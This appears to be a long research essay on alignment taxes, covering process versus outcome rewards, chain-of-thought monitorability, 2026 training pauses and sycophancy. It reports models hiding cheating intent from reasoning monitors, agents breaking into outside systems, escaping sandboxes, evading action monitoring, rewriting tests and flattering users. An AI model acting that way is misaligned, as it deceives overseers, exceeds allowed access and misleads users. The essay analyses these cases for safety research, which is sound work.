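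### From o1 to outcome rewards

OpenAI released the reasoning model o1 in September 2024. That month, the LessWrong post that made the general case for a negative tax presented o1 as the strongest evidence yet that rewarding each step improves both capability and alignment. It cited o1's fourfold improvement on a test of resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. A commenter replied that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied using process supervision in its documentation.

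The commenter was right to object. The results show that o1 was more capable and harder to jailbreak than earlier models, but not which rewards made it so. In the system card for o3 and o4-mini, two later models, OpenAI says its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, which could use either kind of reward. The card also describes deliberative alignment, a method that gets models to reason about OpenAI's safety policies when they receive a risky request. Such reasoning could make a model harder to jailbreak even if every reward depended on the final answer.

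DeepSeek was more open about its methods, reporting in January 2025 that it had trained the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 mainly with outcome rewards. Rules checked the answers to mathematics problems, tests checked the code, and a further reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning in the required format. The team had also tried process reward models and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts. It struggled to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was right, since automatic labels were unreliable and human labelling didn't scale. The model being trained could also exploit a learned reward model, and retraining the reward model took extra computing power and complicated the process.

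The DeepSeek team agreed that process reward models were good at ranking finished solutions, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested, but thought their benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning was too small to justify the additional computing. The baseline had also changed. In 2023 the alternative to process supervision was an outcome reward model that picked solutions from a pool. By 2025 it was a model trained directly on checked answers, without a learned reward model, and process supervision had not been shown to beat that.

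Some theoretical work suggests that step labels are less necessary than they seem. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether learning from outcomes inherently requires much more data. They assume that the total reward of a solution is the sum of hidden rewards for its steps. Their method looks for a step-reward function whose sums match the observed totals, then uses it in place of step labels. If J(π) is the true average reward of a policy π (a way of choosing steps) and Ĵ(π) is the estimate from the recovered step rewards, then with probability at least 1 − δ

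|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of scored solutions, and |R| is the number of reward functions considered. The symbol ≲ means the inequality holds up to a constant factor. With everything else fixed, doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many solutions for the same guarantee. That is a large increase, but the growth is polynomial, and the usual worry was that it would be exponential.

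The factor C, which measures coverage, is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes some step in some situation and how often the policy that produced the data did. Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. If the data came from random choices and the new policy always takes the first option, it takes each of its steps twice as often as the old policy did, so C is 2. But it produces its complete sequence 1,024 times as often. Earlier analyses of outcome supervision depended on the ratio for complete sequences, and Jia and colleagues showed that the ratio for single steps is enough.

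The result is less reassuring for language models. The "situation" is normally all the text so far, so the last step identifies the complete solution and the two ratios are equal. Outcome supervision is still not much harder than process supervision, which depends on the same ratio, but both may need impractical amounts of data. The theorem is also about how well a policy can maximise the total reward. If that reward comes from an answer key, the solution with the crossed-out sixes gets full marks, and the model can't learn that the step was wrong from any amount of this data.

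Jia and colleagues also proved that a step's advantage, which developers compute from outcomes, can serve as an ideal process reward for maximising the outcome. To estimate it, a developer has a model finish a solution many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, and counts how often it reaches the right answer. If the success rate rises from 40% to 70%, the step has an advantage of 0.3. But a model that has just written 1/4 will nearly always go on to answer 5, so this method would reward the crossing-out. The method rewards individual steps, as process supervision does, but without the human judgement that was supposed to make process supervision safer.

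Work in 2026 has tended to combine the two kinds of feedback. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, use process supervision to reward the sound opening steps of solutions that fail later, which outcome rewards treat as worthless. They too describe the scores of process reward models as often noisy. Yang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling Process Supervision with Outcome-Based Credit in Agentic Policy Optimization*, apply the idea to agents that take many actions in a simulated environment. Their starting point is GRPO, a common algorithm that runs several attempts at a task and gives every action in an attempt the same credit A, depending on how the attempt's reward compares with the group's average. Their method, TASPO, gives the action at turn t the credit

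A × w_t, where 1 − ε ≤ w_t ≤ 1 + ε

with ε below 1 and weights that average 1 over the attempt. To set the weights, the model rescores its own actions after reading advice drawn from successful attempts at the same task. Actions that the advice makes more likely get more of the credit in a successful attempt and less of the blame in a failed one.

TASPO improved on GRPO by an average of 10.6% across three sets of tasks and three small models. With the 3-billion-parameter model, the success rate on simulated household tasks rose from 74.2% to 86.3%. A method that learned only from the step-level signal reached 28.1%. The model itself produced this signal, so the result is weak evidence about careful human labels. But it shows that detailed feedback can be much worse than a reliable check at the end.

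The weights in TASPO are always positive, so a bad action in a successful attempt still earns credit, though less. Yang and colleagues designed it that way to keep the verified outcome as the main basis for credit. Their method uses step-level feedback to make agents succeed more often, but an agent that succeeded by cheating would still learn to cheat. The part of process supervision that improves performance can therefore be used without the part that was meant to improve safety.

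### The safety advice reverses

In 2023 the case for process supervision relied on the assumption that improving a model's written steps also improved its reasoning. Uesato and colleagues had already warned that a model's written reasoning need not reflect what happens inside the network, especially where the model might deceive. As reasoning models improved, safety researchers became more interested in using the written reasoning as evidence. In March 2025 OpenAI reported that its models had become increasingly good at exploiting flaws in their tasks and reward functions. Nobody can check thousands of lines of complex code for every such exploit, but a second model can read the first one's reasoning and flag a plan to cheat.

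*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains why this can work. Training usually rewards a model for outputs that look good, so a model with bad intentions learns to keep them out of its outputs. Its reasoning may still reveal them if training doesn't reward or penalize that reasoning. A monitor that spots a problem can block the response, replace it with a safer action or send it to a person for review. If developers also start rewarding reasoning that looks good, they may lose this evidence.

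Suppose cheating on a task earns 1 point, an honest attempt earns 0.3 on average, and a grader subtracts 0.8 whenever the written reasoning reveals an intention to cheat. Cheating openly now earns 0.2, which is less than honesty, but cheating without mentioning it still earns 1. The penalty could make a model honest, but the model scores higher if it hides its intention and keeps cheating. In experiments published in 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that a model can learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while it continues to misbehave. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the study as a warning against forcibly correcting a model's reasoning.

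The old advice and the new advice conflict less when the grader checks facts. A person labeling the step "16/64 = 1/4" can verify that it is true, however the model arrived at it. Step rewards might still teach a model to write the equation without showing that it crossed out the sixes, which would improve the text but not the method. A grader judging the model's intentions has only the model's word. Rewarding correct math is therefore less risky than rewarding claims of good intent, but both influence the text that a monitor has to read.

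OpenAI had partly adopted the new view by the time it launched o1. It said then that it would not train policy compliance or user preferences into the chain of thought, but that statement left open whether it rewarded reasoning steps for being correct. It later had a broader policy against grading the reasoning directly during reinforcement learning, and in September 2026 it listed keeping automated graders away from the reasoning among its practices.

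Following the policy has proved difficult. In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally shown the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, to graders during some of their training. Graders are models whose scores feed into the reward. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports no clear loss of monitorability, but OpenAI couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough grading of the reasoning would damage monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, written by an outside researcher, mostly agrees with the analysis.

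Anthropic accidentally trained against its models' chain of thought (CoT), or written reasoning, more than once, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, notes that Anthropic relied little on readable reasoning in its risk assessments and so had less reason to prioritize protecting it.

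### What it costs to keep reasoning readable

In December 2025 OpenAI defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as whether it is deceiving someone. It found that models that reason for longer tend to be easier to monitor. A developer can often get similar capability from a large model that reasons briefly or a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model is easier to monitor but takes more computing power to run, and OpenAI calls this extra computing power the monitorability tax. It is the same kind of measure as Leike's performance tax, with the model that is harder to monitor as the baseline.

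The definition covers only the cost of running the model. A developer that leaves the reasoning ungraded also gives up any improvement that grading could have brought, and may not want customers to see the ungraded reasoning. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, and showed them a summary instead. It acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages. For example, a summary is less useful than the full reasoning to someone looking for a mistake in a long calculation.

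So far, ordinary reinforcement learning does not seem to have reduced monitorability much. OpenAI followed two of its frontier training runs and found no meaningful decline on average at current scales. But on some tasks that the models could do with little written reasoning, the reasoning got shorter during training and monitorability fell. More capable models will be able to do more tasks with little written reasoning, so average monitorability could look stable for some time while it falls on such tasks.

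OpenAI has since released many of its monitorability tests for other developers to use, and has added results to the system cards of o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. Asking a model follow-up questions and monitoring the reasoning behind its replies also made misbehaviour easier to predict in the 2025 experiments, though this took still more computing.

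## Whether the competitiveness test still separates methods

OpenAI keeps graders away from its models' reasoning even though grading might improve the models, and every major developer pays for RLHF and safety training. If developers can afford all the alignment methods in use, the competitiveness test may no longer help anybody choose between them. The argument has three premises:

1. The test exists to remove proposals that cost too much to adopt.
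2. All of today's alignment methods pass it.
3. A test that everything passes can't rank anything.

It would follow that competitiveness is no longer a reason to prefer one method to another.

Information theory puts a number on the loss. If a share p of proposals passes, finding out whether a given proposal passed provides on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits of information. Suppose that 8 of 11 proposals pass. Each result is then worth about 0.85 bits, close to the maximum of one bit, which occurs when half of them pass. If all 11 pass, each result is worth nothing, because everybody knew it in advance. The same is true if all 11 fail. These counts are invented, and the formula measures only how much the results vary. A coin toss would provide a full bit per proposal and no guidance.

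The premise about ranking is true, but the test was never a way to rank the methods that pass it. With eight of 11 proposals passing, it rules out three and leaves the rest unranked. Hubinger treated competitiveness as a necessary condition and used other criteria to compare the proposals that met it. The argument therefore depends mainly on whether today's methods all pass.

### What the test separated in 2020

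Competitiveness did distinguish between proposals when Hubinger applied it. He gave reasons rather than scores, and his reasons differed a good deal between proposals.

Under the STEM AI proposal, developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools, which show what happens inside a network, to check that its reasoning stays within those subjects. A model with little information about people should be worse at tricking them. Hubinger called performance competitiveness one of the biggest obstacles, because the restriction could severely limit the system's uses. However, solving problems such as protein folding might be worth more than any other use of advanced AI, so the system could satisfy someone who mainly wants those benefits. It would be a poor choice for someone who wants help aligning the next system, because its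 safety depends on not reasoning about humans, which alignment research requires. STEM AI could even make advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

Microscope AI would leave the decisions to people. Developers would train a model to predict data, check that it does nothing except predict, and then study its internals to learn what it has discovered. Hubinger expected the training to be competitive, but didn't know how much it would cost to extract the knowledge. He was most doubtful about performance, since no AI agent would act on what people learned. Microscope AI might be enough for an executive who makes a few important decisions, but it wouldn't be enough for a company that wants millions of small decisions, each worth too little to justify hiring a person.

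In imitative amplification, a person answers questions with a model's help, and the developer trains the model to imitate the assisted person. The improved model then helps the person give better answers, and the cycle repeats. Hubinger thought this would probably be training-competitive if the main uses of AGI turned out to be mental work, but not if they required fine motor control. The method's performance depends on whether people can always break a hard task into easier ones. It would fail at any task that needs a flash of insight people can't reach that way.

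A variant rewards the model for answers that the assisted person approves of. People often recognise good ideas they couldn't have had themselves, so this variant might outperform imitation. But it can also reward the model for fooling the person. The variant may therefore be more competitive than imitation but less safe, and a researcher who looked only at safety would miss the performance that imitation might lose.

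None of these proposals failed outright. Hubinger's judgements were useful because they specified which uses each proposal would be good enough for, which a simple pass or fail would not have shown. Some of his conditions are also easier to judge now. Developers sell agents that write and run code, and it isn't practical for a person to make every small decision in that work, so microscope AI looks less competitive than it did in 2020.

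### Which methods are missing from the list

A list of the alignment methods that large developers use leaves out those whose tax they found too high. Leike argued in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* that models with a performance tax lose customers, so methods that impose one spread less. The better the competitiveness test predicts which methods developers will adopt, the larger the share of adopted methods that will pass it. Suppose researchers propose 44 methods, and developers adopt 11 and reject 33 because their tax is too high. All 11 adopted methods pass the test, so it provides no information for telling them apart. Across all 44, it provides 0.81 bits per proposal, almost as much as when 8 of 11 passed.

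Methods also disappear because they don't work or never reach anyone who could use them, so a long list of forgotten proposals wouldn't prove that cost eliminated them. Process reward models are a better-documented case, since DeepSeek tried them and rejected them partly because of their cost. If methods that developers tried and dropped are counted, one such rejection refutes the claim that every method passes the competitiveness test.

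Using a base model as the baseline also makes the test look easier to pass than it is. RLHF passes comfortably against a base model, but a competitor who ignores safety would use RLHF too.

### A pass at one level of capability

A method that developers can afford today may become unaffordable as systems improve. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt asks how much total investment in safety, S, a dangerous technology needs once total investment in its capabilities has reached C. If both are in dollars, the tax is the ratio

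t(C) = S(C) / C

Builders solved much of the problem of fire with fire-resistant materials, which they can also use in ever larger buildings. In such cases S levels off and the tax shrinks. In computer security, each new kind of system brings new ways to attack it, so S keeps rising. Cotton-Barratt expects most problems to combine the two patterns, with a peak somewhere in the middle. A weak technology needs little safety work. Once people have learned everything useful about making a mature technology safe, they pay only to apply what they know. In between, they also have to pay for the research.

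Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology needs $1 million of safety work when $100 million has gone into capabilities, $300 million at $1 billion, and $500 million at $10 billion. The tax is 1%, then 30%, then 5%. A developer willing to spend up to 10% can afford safety at the first and last levels but not the middle one, and a test at the first level would not reveal the 30% peak. Between the first two levels, the developer has to spend about one more dollar on safety for every three more on capabilities. If the capabilities arrive in one sudden jump, nearly all new spending may have to go to safety for a while. Cotton-Barratt guesses that the height of the peak matters most for how hard it is to coordinate, followed by how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and what the tax is in the long run.

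He also replaces the single line between safe and unsafe with a set of contours, one for each level of risk. The same 5% tax might reduce the risk of disaster to one in a thousand for a well-understood technology and leave it at one in five for a poorly understood one. Almost any method's tax is tolerable if the developer accepts enough risk, so calling a tax tolerable means little without stating how much risk remains.

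Cotton-Barratt's curves are illustrations and use no measurements, but he expected the tax for AI to peak when systems are mildly to moderately superintelligent. If so, all the experiments on chat models come from an early part of the curve, where the tax is low.

Many safety measures can also be adjusted to trade safety against competitiveness, and some alignment researchers think such trade-offs are inevitable in advanced AI. A developer has to decide how long to test a system, how many of an agent's plans a person must understand before it acts, and how much money and internet access it gets. Some testing reveals enough faults to justify the time it takes. Beyond that, each additional week makes the release safer but delays it. Requiring human approval might be practical once a day but ruinous for every line of code, so whether it is competitive depends on how often it is required. The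 worst case is a design that can't match an unsafe system however much extra time or money it gets, and that also isn't capable enough for alignment research.

### What developers gave up in 2026

The largest competitive disadvantages of safety in 2026 were delays and withheld products, which no benchmark measures. In February, Anthropic revised its safety policy and dropped an unconditional pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. In effect, Anthropic applied the competitiveness test to its own pledge and found that the pledge failed.

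However, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, cited two reasons for strengthening safeguards. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and an upcoming model called Astra showed signs of reaching OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had paused frontier training efforts and shifted resources to safety. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, it restricted the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of testers, which imposed a deliberate performance tax on other security firms.

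Later that month a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that it also barred internet access. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

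Anthropic's founders had hoped to build AI carefully, succeed commercially and get other companies to compete on safety. In September, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that this was no longer enough, and that companies had to slow the growth of capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. In November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January.

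The postponement will last at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic may extend it if safety and security haven't improved enough by January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others. It also paused the general release of new advanced models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Scripps News) quotes Amodei as writing of "costly delays".

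Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the independent blog Tech Trenches, points out that index funds had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes. The rise is therefore weak evidence that investors thought the delay would not hurt the company, or would even help it. The post also quotes Anthropic's prospectus, which warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". I give the prospectus more weight than one morning's share price.

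Some of the work that delayed the two developers wasn't alignment work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security issues and built restricted computing clusters to protect its models from theft. A company with no interest in alignment would also want to keep rivals from stealing its models. The alignment tax is only the part of the delay that such a company would have avoided, and neither developer has published figures that separate that part from the rest.

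These cases show that safety can be expensive and that a leading developer can sometimes afford it. They can't show how often it can, because the sample of pauses has the same bias as the sample of methods. The public hears mainly about the pauses companies decide to make, and companies usually don't announce the ones they rejected as too expensive.

The table scores five methods. A method passes if a developer in a strong position can adopt it without losing that position.

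| Method | Baseline | Performance | Money and computing power | Time | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RLHF | Base model | Large gain in usefulness | Human labels and a little computing power | Months | Passes easily |
| Refusal training | Helpful-only model | Some loss, including wrongly refused requests | Small | Little, when mixed into post-training | Passes with a positive tax |
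| Process reward models | Rewards for checked answers | Little added benefit in large-scale reinforcement learning | Step labels and extra computing power | Extra work to define steps and retrain the reward model | Failed at DeepSeek |
| Preserving monitorability | A model that is harder to monitor | Loss of any gain from grading the reasoning | Extra computing power for each answer | No known delay | Passes so far |
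| Withholding a model | Immediate release | Customers do without the model | Lost sales | Weeks or months | Depends on the lead |

The results vary even in this short list. They would vary more if every row used the best unaligned rival as its baseline, because RLHF would then lose its large advantage.

### How a lead, a rival's delay or a law changes the result

Whether a developer can withhold or delay a model and stay ahead depends on the size of its lead. If it slows down and its rivals don't, its lead shrinks by the length of the delay. Mathur reports Amodei's view that leading US companies are often only a few months apart, while Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, just under a quarter of a six-month lead over a Chinese one, and all of a one-month lead.

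Delays also add up. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead. A company that has just lost part of its lead this way is less able to delay again, even if the next delay would reduce risk more.

A larger lead makes it easier to put more resources into safety. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that a careful developer under competitive pressure will devote more resources to safety as it becomes more capable, provided that each further advance is worth less to it than the last. The effect is weaker in practice because capability advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations and hacking.

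The spread of advances has a convenient side when the leader slows down. If rivals learn from the leader, part of the leader's delay also delays them. With f as the share of the delay that reaches the rival, the remaining lead is

L − (1 − f)d

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are about six to seven months behind the US and would be thirteen to fourteen months behind if they couldn't follow it closely. They train on the outputs of American models and copy methods that others have already tested, which saves computing power. If US companies waited six more months to release new models, Chinese companies would have roughly six months' fewer new models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. ChinaTalk expects limits on American computing power or on automated AI research to reduce the lead more, though probably not to eliminate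 it.

This helps less when one American company acts alone, because Chinese developers can learn from its American competitors instead. It also can't sustain a very long slowdown, since Chinese developers make progress of their own. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires an international agreement. For illustration, take a slowdown of three years and a lead of seven months. The US would keep some of its lead only if

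(1 − f) × 36 < 7

which means that more than 80% of the American delay would have to reach China. Copying alone is unlikely to achieve that, but an agreement that both sides observe could.

If Lifland is right, no developer acting alone can adopt a plan that reduces the risk enough and still stay competitive. The competitiveness test would again fail to separate methods, this time because every adequate method would fail it. It would still show that the obstacle is the lack of an agreement, not the choice of method. Amodei disagrees about what to do and considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

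A domestic law can have the same effect among American companies as an agreement would have between countries. Amodei proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before they use a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. A company that is six weeks ahead might lose first place if it waited alone. If all its American rivals wait too, it may keep its position among them, although its lead over foreign rivals could still shrink. The wait would also set developers back by less than 60 to 90 days, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

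Anthropic is trying a 14-day version by itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls this hopelessly inadequate. The difference between 14 days and 60 to 90 days roughly indicates how much more a company may accept when its rivals have to accept it too.

Amodei's proposals would also let regulators block the training or release of a model with unacceptable risks. Under an effective law of this kind, a developer would only have to match the best unaligned system that a rival could legally use, rather than the best one a rival could build. The competitiveness test can therefore mislead lawmakers. A measure may fail the test because nobody requires it, which is a poor argument against requiring it.

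### Filtering, comparing and ranking

Researchers could keep the test as a filter for new proposals. A Redwood Research post reports that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers, and that thinking about a company's constraints led Redwood's own researchers to better ideas. But its author also worries that this habit encouraged too much thought about what people with little influence can achieve, and too little about how to change the way developers handle dangerous AI. In 2025, a strict filter might have ruled out training pauses as unrealistic, but OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training within the following year.

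The competitiveness test is therefore most useful when it is used to reject proposals for a stated developer, lead over competitors and level of capability. If a proposal is rejected as uncompetitive for a company with a one-month lead and no help from the law, it can be reconsidered if any of those conditions change.

Another option is to measure every method against the best unaligned rival, which would stop developers from crediting safety training with the general benefits of post-training. Yoon and colleagues trained a pair of models, one with safety data and one without, and for some methods a model like the second reasonably approximates that rival. The greater problem is that a low tax can mean a method does very little. Adding a single refusal to the training data, for example, has a tax of almost zero and makes the model no safer, but ranking methods by tax alone would put it near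 the top.

Ranking methods by the safety they provide relative to their alignment tax avoids this mistake. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) provides figures for such a comparison. The researchers pretrained several models with 6.9 billion parameters, varying only the text about AI. They then asked the models, in thousands of scenarios, to choose between an aligned action and a misaligned one that would, for example, help an AI gain resources or avoid shutdown. An ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most text about AI from the training data reduced this to 31%. Adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up about 1% of the training text, reduced it to 9%.

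The added documents lowered the average score on seven capability benchmarks by at most four percentage points, so the method removed at least nine points of misaligned choices for each benchmark point lost. Misaligned choices fell nearly as much on questions that the invented documents didn't cover, from 40% to 6%. After both models had received the same post-training and a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them. That is still at least six points for each benchmark point lost, assuming the same four-point maximum loss. Adding the documents only during the last tenth of base-model training produced most of the benefit, so a developer could try the method without retraining a model from scratch.

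Removing text about AI and adding the invented documents would probably both leave a developer competitive, so a pass-or-fail test wouldn't distinguish between them. They can still be ranked by how often the resulting models made misaligned choices. But these were small models choosing between two written options, and a model that hides its aims would also choose the aligned option, so the ranking may not show which method is safer.

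If a method makes a model more useful, the loss of usefulness is negative and the ratio of risk reduction to lost usefulness has no sensible meaning. A developer should adopt such a method, provided it does no harm. The ratio can also mislead when a large measure can't be adopted in part. Suppose a developer is willing to lose five points of usefulness. One measure reduces the risk of a catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points and loses 0.01 points of usefulness, so its ratio is 10. Another reduces the risk by 20 percentage points and loses all five points, so its ratio is 4. A developer who starts with the best ratio adopts the small measure and then can't add the large one without exceeding the limit. It makes more sense to compare whole packages of measures that stay within the limit. This also accounts for overlap, since two monitors that catch the same mistakes provide less benefit together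 than the sum of their separate benefits.

I think this kind of ranking is the best of the three approaches for a developer choosing among methods that are competitive enough to use, because it is the only one that accounts for how much safety each method provides. It works best when the people pushing for safety can choose the measures. Redwood Research gives the example of valuable employees who could threaten to quit. If the company will make concessions up to some limit, these employees can ask for the ones that reduce the risk most.

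Companies also respond to regulators, outside assessors, the public and employees who know little about the risks. Redwood Research argues that a company will then choose whatever satisfies the people applying the pressure, and that a less efficient measure may be the better one to demand if outsiders can understand and verify it. Anthropic's delay would be hard to verify. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. In October 2026, Redwood Research and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI's agents could have used a flaw to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

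## Whether commercial success is evidence that a method aligns models

Outsiders can rarely verify a developer's safety fixes, but they can see which training methods developers adopt and which models customers pay for. It is tempting to treat that success as evidence of alignment, since every large developer uses RLHF and must have found it worth paying for. How much the evidence is worth depends on what developers would have done if the method had pleased users without aligning anything. In Bayes' rule, the odds that a method aligns models, as opposed to only pleasing users, change as follows:

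odds after adoption = odds before × P(adopted | aligns) / P(adopted | only pleases)

The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. If it equals 1, adoption teaches nothing.

Suppose someone thinks a new method has a 30% chance of aligning models and a 70% chance of only pleasing users. A developer would have a 90% chance of adopting it if it aligns models and an 85% chance if it only pleases users. The ratio of those two chances is 1.06, so learning that one developer adopted the method raises the 30% to 31%. Five independent adoptions would raise it to 36%, but developers copy one another and sell to similar customers, so later adoptions add little evidence.

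The 90% figure is based on the assumption that methods which align models also please users. If half of these methods annoy users instead, and developers adopt only 10% of those, an aligning method has a 50% chance of adoption and the ratio falls to 0.59. Adoption is then evidence against alignment and lowers its probability from 30% to 20%.

Adoption is much better evidence about failures that drive customers away. For example, a method that teaches models to follow instructions might have a 90% chance of adoption, compared with 10% for one that doesn't. Adoption is then nine times as likely if the method works, so seeing it adopted raises the same 30% probability that it works to 79%. People's preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 is good evidence of this kind, but only about following instructions.

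### Failures that customers notice and failures that they don't

A customer will leave over a failure only if they notice it, trace it to the model and care about it. Ignoring instructions is a failure that meets all three conditions. For example, someone who asks for one paragraph and gets nine sees immediately that the model didn't do what they asked.

Users take longer to notice invented facts. A lawyer who looks up every citation will discover that a court case doesn't exist, but someone reading about medieval trade for pleasure may repeat an invented detail for years. If a coding agent rewrites a test so that its faulty program passes, the user will be disappointed in the agent when the program breaks, but only if somebody then looks at the test.

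Customers can see flattery, but they may mistake it for sound judgement or simply enjoy it. The finished work looks the same whether or not the model concealed its reasoning. A model that behaves well only when observed will pass a customer's trial, because the customer is observing it.

Customers can also miss a failure because it is rare. Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that excellent average performance can conceal rare but severe failures. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. If each customer gives it 1,000 tasks, about 99 in 100 will never see a disaster and could still recommend the model. A million such customers would experience about 10,000 disasters between them. Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and ticket sales can't show whether an aircraft meets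 that target.

Market pressure can therefore substitute for alignment work when models ignore instructions. It can also substitute when they invent facts or fake test passes, to the extent that customers check. A company with no interest in safety would pay to fix these problems because they cost it sales. But the pressure comes after the damage, so it is useful only where the damage is small enough to learn from.

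Customers put almost no pressure on developers to fix models that conceal their reasoning or behave well only when observed, so somebody has to look for these problems. For example, OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns that halted GPT-6.1 Astra. The market may even push developers to make models more flattering.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI saw this happen with GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

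The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's responses. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes user ratings probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable responses. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and has published no experiment that separates the effects of the changes.

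Before launch, the update did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. None of the tests that OpenAI used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable test results over its expert testers' impressions and launched the update.

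The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's community forum, quotes the company's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

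OpenAI couldn't tell from the A/B tests whether it had built a better adviser or a more flattering one. Users liked the more flattering one, but they would probably have liked a better adviser too, so the likelihood ratio was near 1. The testers' vague unease was more informative, because a better adviser would have been less likely to cause it.

The withdrawal gives some support to using the market as a test of alignment, since feedback from many users helped expose the problem within days. But this flattery was extreme, and a model that flatters slightly more with each update might never provoke enough complaints to expose the problem. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over such behaviour even when A/B tests suggest that users initially prefer the new model.

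### Whether people's preferences reward agreement

The customers in OpenAI's tests were not unusual. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In one, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed what they had done or didn't. Those who talked to the affirming chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they were in the right and 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the other one.

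Participants nevertheless rated affirming replies 9 to 15% higher in quality across the three experiments. They also trusted the affirming chatbots more and said they were more willing to consult them again, by 13% in the live conversations. Many called these chatbots "objective" or "fair", so they had failed to recognise the flattery.

The researchers conclude that market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem. Their experiments support this for first impressions, since they measured what people said they would do right after one conversation. Someone who loses a friend over bad advice might think differently a year later. But companies also collect ratings right after a conversation, and they train on those ratings.

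Preference-training datasets show a weaker pattern. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreement is sycophantic only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. They had a language model grade how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. In a check on 299 examples, the model's judgements of inappropriate agreement matched the majority of human graders 92% of the time.

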